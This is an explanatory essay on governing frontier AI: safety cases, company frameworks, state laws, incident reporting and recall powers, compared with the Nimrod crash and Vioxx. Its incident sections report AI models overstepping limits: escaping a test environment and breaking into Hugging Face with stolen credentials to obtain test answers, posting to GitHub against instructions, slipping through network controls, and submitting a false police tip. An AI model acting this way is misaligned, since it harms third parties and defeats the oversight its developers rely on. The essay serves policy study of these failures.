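On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and the people involved assumed they were safe and treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without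 properly reading the reports, and the Ministry of Defence's project team accepted it.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger. He wanted short, readable documents, in proportion to the risk, written with the people who operate the equipment and kept up to date. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in a 2011 paper that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence on how well safety cases work, so their long use in nuclear power and offshore oil does not prove that they prevent accidents.

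An AI company has no 30-year record that could make it complacent, but its staff may want to release the model they are assessing. Leveson's remedy of looking for flaws would help if the people doing it had the authority to delay the release.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Most leading AI companies have a general policy, called a *frontier safety framework*, that is supposed to determine when such arguments are necessary. It states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, finds that the frameworks share features such as conditions for halting development, commitments to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, and plans for updates.

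OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

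Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Management, which also answers for revenue and launch dates, can therefore overrule its safety advisers.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion from its Preparedness Framework to its usage policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if the required safeguards were not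 ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause would achieve little while its competitors carried on.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frequent revision. He compares the frameworks to early versions of a product, which a company releases to find the faults, and warns that fully researched standards could take decades. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. This is a fair defence of vague first drafts, but the argument by Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, is less useful for judging a company that weakens a clear rule just as the rule starts to constrain it.

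### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, at least makes such changes visible. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, including how they set thresholds, protect model weights and manage risks from internal use
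- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons
- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessment and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, which the public does not see.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar and, from 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

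Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers SB 53 and the EU's code for general-purpose models. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law, and may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator may therefore find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

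### Whether companies keep their commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than poor security. Outsiders still could not confirm that those companies had met this commitment.

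On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of arrangement and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The evaluators have more access than most outsiders have had, but less than an employee has.

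### Risks before release

A review timed to a product launch would have missed the best-known AI incident of 2026, which happened during internal testing. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the test answers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

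The same month, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although its instructions limited it to the company's messaging system. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and later resumed it in a limited form, as NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports.

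Internal models also help build their successors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. A flaw that such a model introduced into the next one's training, accidentally or not, could be hard to find and expensive to remove.

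*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track the problem. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If a team's AI systems produce work that needs 1,000 hours of careful checking a week and staff provide 300, the gap is 700 hours. If better tools then let staff do the equivalent of 600 hours, but the amount of work triples, the gap grows to 2,400 hours.

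Automation can also narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to measure, for instance, how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert the research. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence. But these metrics do not show when a company should stop.

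### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues offer one possible stopping rule: work should halt when the people responsible for it no longer understand it. A *comprehension audit* would test this as follows:

1. Independent auditors follow the company's research and select a piece of it, such as a change to how a model is trained.
2. The people who directed the work explain it in a meeting, without help from AI.
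3. The auditors grade the answers. Between them, the staff must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they produced it. Nobody has to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the field generally understands.
4. If the staff fail, they stop development and any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. They can appeal.
5. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

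The idea responds to a real weakness, because approval from a person who doesn't understand the code provides no scrutiny. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This is indirect evidence, since reviewers may comment less on better code, and open-source projects may differ from the leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well.

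No one has yet shown that comprehension audits catch dangerous work, and a team can fully understand a change and still be wrong about its safety. The audits would also slow down any company that adopted them when its competitors did not. If AI research moves beyond what people can follow, the rule would stop the research. Supporters would see that as the rule's purpose, but a company in a close race would probably abandon the rule at that point unless the law applied it to everyone.

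### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The pause covered models intended for release and lasted two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under new rules, staff who received an alert about a likely serious security violation were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

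The next incident came on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did detect the access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later.

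OpenAI stopped the training run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Because the assumptions had been written down, engineers could see exactly which one had failed. The episode also shows how easily a plausible assumption can be wrong.

During the pause, OpenAI proposed that every major reinforcement learning run have structured safety documentation before it continues. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

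OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the system that followed. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next:

1. **Research.** The model trains in isolation, with no live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break the containment. Staff can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.
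2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. It can reach more systems, so the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on monitoring.
3. **External deployment.** Customers get access.

These reviews begin early enough to address the July and September incidents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the company's internal monitoring, and OpenAI later extended its coverage. Business Today reports that the new system would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face break-in. That result comes from replaying an incident the system's designers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a future incident.

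The most important difference from offshore oil is that OpenAI does not need a regulator to accept its safety case. Even inside the company, it is unclear when review is required, because the November post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes and alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and made deceptive safety promises. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

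### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model without citing any incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of *pretraining*, the long initial stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

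Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the general release of some new models until it could improve its misuse filters, and had limited employees' use of another while it strengthened monitoring. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on more capable successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

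Six weeks is a significant delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's rapid progress also gives it reason for caution. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

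Critics doubt how much the delay means. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and it released two new models in November. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its objection to the lack of outside checks is harder to answer and applies equally to OpenAI's decision to resume training.

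### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Internal reviewers depend on the company for their jobs. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the incident. He wrote that the company's reason, given only verbally, concerned how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real cause was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI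 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang warning that remaining staff would conclude they could be next.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denies that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

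OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company with dangerous models needs to control confidential information. But even if the dismissals were justified, reviewers who don't know why their colleagues were dismissed may also avoid legitimate contact with outsiders.

Whistleblower law gives limited protection to AI company employees who disclose safety concerns. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff whose job is to address the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law protects reports to the state attorney general,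 federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so a researcher who tells METR too much may have no protection under this law.

### Insiders' knowledge and interests

Internal review has advantages because employees can see training data, failed experiments and private warnings that an outsider might not know to ask for. They can also act immediately, whereas no regulator would have been examining OpenAI's September alert three minutes after it appeared.

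Those advantages matter more for finding a problem and stopping work than for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the people deciding want the project to continue and a competitor may overtake them while they wait. BAE's engineers knew the Nimrod well, but their expertise did not help once they assumed the aircraft was safe. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, also argues that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

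It would be sensible to let insiders stop work on their own authority but require someone outside the company to accept the safety case before the riskiest work resumes. Amodei's proposals would partly do this, because regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. The practical difficulty is finding enough qualified reviewers to answer within days, since a company that expects a long wait for permission to restart has a reason not to stop.

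## Monitoring and correction after release

Any review before release relies on a limited number of trials, and some harms are too rare to appear in them. If a drug causes a serious side effect in 1 patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people, the upper end of a typical Phase 3 trial, will probably see no cases.

1. The chance that one patient escapes the side effect is 1 − 1/10,000, or 0.9999.
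2. The chance that all 3,000 escape it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74.
3. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore about 26%.

A drug trial will probably not reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. If five million people then take the drug, about 500 of them will suffer that side effect. By the rule of three, the company would need to test about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case would not prove that the drug was responsible. Trials also tend to leave out very frail patients, and they may last only months even when patients will take the drug for years.

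### How drug monitoring works

Monitoring usually starts with spontaneous reports. In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to the FDA or the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 15 days to pass on a serious case if the label does not mention the side effect. Most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

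The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so analysts compare proportions. If 3% of reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the threefold difference is a *signal*, meaning a reason to investigate.

Once a drug is on the market, the FDA can require its manufacturer to run a follow-up study. The agency can also search health records through its Sentinel system, in which insurers and hospitals run the same query on their own data and return the totals. These searches count the people who took the drug without harm as well as those who became ill. The results can still mislead, because doctors may prescribe a drug mainly to sicker patients.

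If the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can order a new warning on the label, limit who may prescribe the drug or move to withdraw it. A warning is quicker than a withdrawal and keeps the drug available, but it helps only if doctors act on it.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. The drug was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and about 20 million Americans took it. In March 2000, a trial of some 8,000 arthritis patients confirmed the stomach benefit. It also found four to five times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it.

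FDA could not yet order a label change, so it had to negotiate with Merck, and the label did not describe Vioxx's heart risk until April 2002. A later trial, this time with a placebo group, tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. It found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first sign of the risk.

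Spontaneous reports were little help because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had no particular reason to suspect the painkiller Vioxx. Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the existing trials and concluded that the danger had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck disputed this conclusion. Graham and colleagues (2005) used the records of a large Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies one plan's results to the whole country.

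The safety signal came less than a year after the drug was approved. Most of the delay came from the argument over what the signal meant, and the drug stayed on sale while that argument went on. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require follow-up studies and label changes.

### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

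The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports the following year. Its staff remove names from the reports and send out warnings about the hazards. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

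Protecting people who report near misses matters because a near miss leaves no wreckage, and often only the crew knows about it. A pilot who could lose their licence by reporting one is safer staying silent. In 2001 Denmark changed its law to make reporting by air traffic controllers compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The new legal duty probably explains part of that rise, but it is hard to enforce without cooperation when nobody else saw the event.

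### What AI companies must report

The main laws on AI incidents resemble the rule for drug manufacturers more than NASA's scheme. They set deadlines and concentrate on serious harm.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force |
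| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Developers, to the AI Office | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
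| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers, to national authorities | The same kinds of harm | Usually 15 days, with less time for deaths and the widest harms | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 |

California's definition covers deception by a model only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition may therefore exclude a model that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody, just as an equivalent aviation rule would have excluded the United flight.

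On 9 October 2026, federal officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a unit President Trump created to oversee AI. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reported requirement came with no stated means of checking compliance and no penalty.

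### What companies have disclosed

California keeps the reports it receives confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. So far, most public information comes from the companies. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic published accounts of its own incidents in July, September and October.

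These accounts show that a developer may not discover what its models have done until months later. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest from April. In a letter from his office, Representative Greg Casar pressed the company on whether it could affirm that these were the only cases. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic came across a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained another break-in, from January.

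Victims are sometimes the first to notice an incident. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). But Hugging Face is a technology company and used its own AI models to detect the intrusion.

Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and warns that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A confidential scheme for reporting near misses could supply some of the information that the legal definitions leave out. It would have to differ from NASA's scheme, because the party at risk of punishment is usually a company, which may have profited from its carelessness. One option is to protect prompt reports of incidents that did no harm, while leaving companies liable for injuries and for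 anything they conceal.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

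Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators.

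Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Reporting after nine days would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 72 days, because both start only when the company discovers the incident. The state laws probably did not cover the tip anyway, since it injured nobody.

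Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases that had "minimal real-world impact". That description seems fair for the tip, but partly by luck, because it went to spam and police officials did not explain why. A test model also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic ended the test that produced the tip and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

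The police had the tip in their records but did not know that an AI model had written it. Requiring automated agents to identify themselves would help in such cases, and developers could check their transcripts continuously instead of months later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a step in that direction, a filter that detects a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because that test was supposed to use live websites.

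### Waymo's freeway ban and recalls

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

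The state acted on near misses and restricted only the conditions in which they had occurred, so Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. Waymo's good crash record excludes freeways, so it could not have shown whether the cars were safe there. A partial ban like this is possible because a car's location is easy to check. Such a ban is harder to apply to AI that writes computer code, because the developer often can't tell whether a request comes from a defender or an attacker.

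Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Carmakers can often fix a software fault by sending an update to every car. Until engineers have written the update, a recall only identifies the danger, and the company or the regulator has to decide whether to limit the cars' use.

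### Ways to correct an AI product

| Means of correction | Who acts | Usual speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a service | The developer | Hours to weeks | Similar faults may remain, and new filters may block harmless requests |
| Restricting customers or uses | The developer or an authority | Hours to days | The developer has to know who its users are and what they are doing |
| Recall | The maker, sometimes under official pressure | Weeks to months | Someone must have a fix and be able to reach every copy |
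| Court order | A judge | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | The side seeking the order needs evidence that the developer may hold |
| Emergency suspension | An authority | Hours | Users lose a tool they may depend on, perhaps because of a mistake |

A restriction can turn into a suspension, as B2B News (2026) reported of the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the government an explicit emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The process would work as follows:

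1. The company maintains the ability to stop the system, cut off particular users or shut it down completely.
2. It reports a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Covered incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and may then order a proportionate response.
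4. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and records, and warns users as far as practicable. The department checks that it has complied.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order.

Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The bill would also require the department to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. These requirements are useful because hospitals and power companies may come to rely on a model that turns out to be faulty.

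Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would probably not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended, but it was still in committee in late November.

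Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said officials were "far more likely" to misuse it or create new problems. He is probably right about speed, since a developer watching its own system can stop it before three officials have conferred. The power would matter more if a developer refused to act or disagreed with the government about the danger. Compared with the secret order of June, the bill would at least define what triggers the power and require a report to Congress.

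### Why nobody can recall published weights

All these means of correction work best when the developer runs the model. Once the developer has published the weights, it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

Websites can stop hosting the model's weights, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. This would make the model harder for casual users to find but would not affect private copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would add little, because it applies to companies that offer a system through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only published weights might not be covered, and could not shut down other people's copies even if it were.

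A developer can patch or suspend a service but not the copies of a model that others have downloaded, so testing has to find serious problems before the weights are published. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards, train the model further and connect it to better tools in later years. A developer could also offer the model as a service for several months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. This would provide evidence from real use while the developer could still correct the model, though attackers might hold back until the weights were published.

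Such checks would delay the benefits of publication. After the break-in, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued that AI safety needs open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender". His company has a commercial interest in this view because its business is hosting models, but defenders do benefit from tools that no supplier can switch off. The case for strict checks is much weaker for a model that has modest abilities or adds little to what people can already download.

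### Learning from use instead of prior control

Some critics of prior control would replace most of it with learning from experience after release. Real use reveals faults that testers did not think of. Thierer also warns that official requirements can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet but no longer compete to exceed. Reason magazine blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

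The argument works well for Waymo's city service. A single crash harms a few people at most, the car records what happened, and the company can correct the whole fleet. Many faults in AI services are similar. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about train times, users will notice and the developer can fix the fault, even if no regulator approved the first version.

Monitoring after release works badly for harms that are hard to trace. Vioxx had been through trials and was used under medical supervision, but the harm it caused still looked like ordinary heart disease. An AI model that slightly worsened many people's medical decisions, or left subtle flaws in the software it wrote, might do damage for years before anyone connected the cases. Monitoring could detect such effects only if someone had arranged in advance to keep the records and had a comparison group.

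Society also cannot learn safely from use when the first harm could be enormous. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. Ten years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%. The good safety record might lead people to relax their precautions, although the risk had not changed.

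Defenders of learning from use can point out that near misses will sometimes give warning before a disaster, as they do in aviation. But an attacker who uses a model to design a pathogen will not report a failed attempt, and the developer may not recognise the attempt.

Releasing a product in stages can combine the two approaches for harms of moderate size. The developer starts with a small group of customers, keeps detailed records and expands access only if the results are good. The size of the group limits what each stage can reveal. By the rule of three, finding no serious harm among 1,000 customers is still compatible with serious harm to 300,000 people once the product has 100 million customers.
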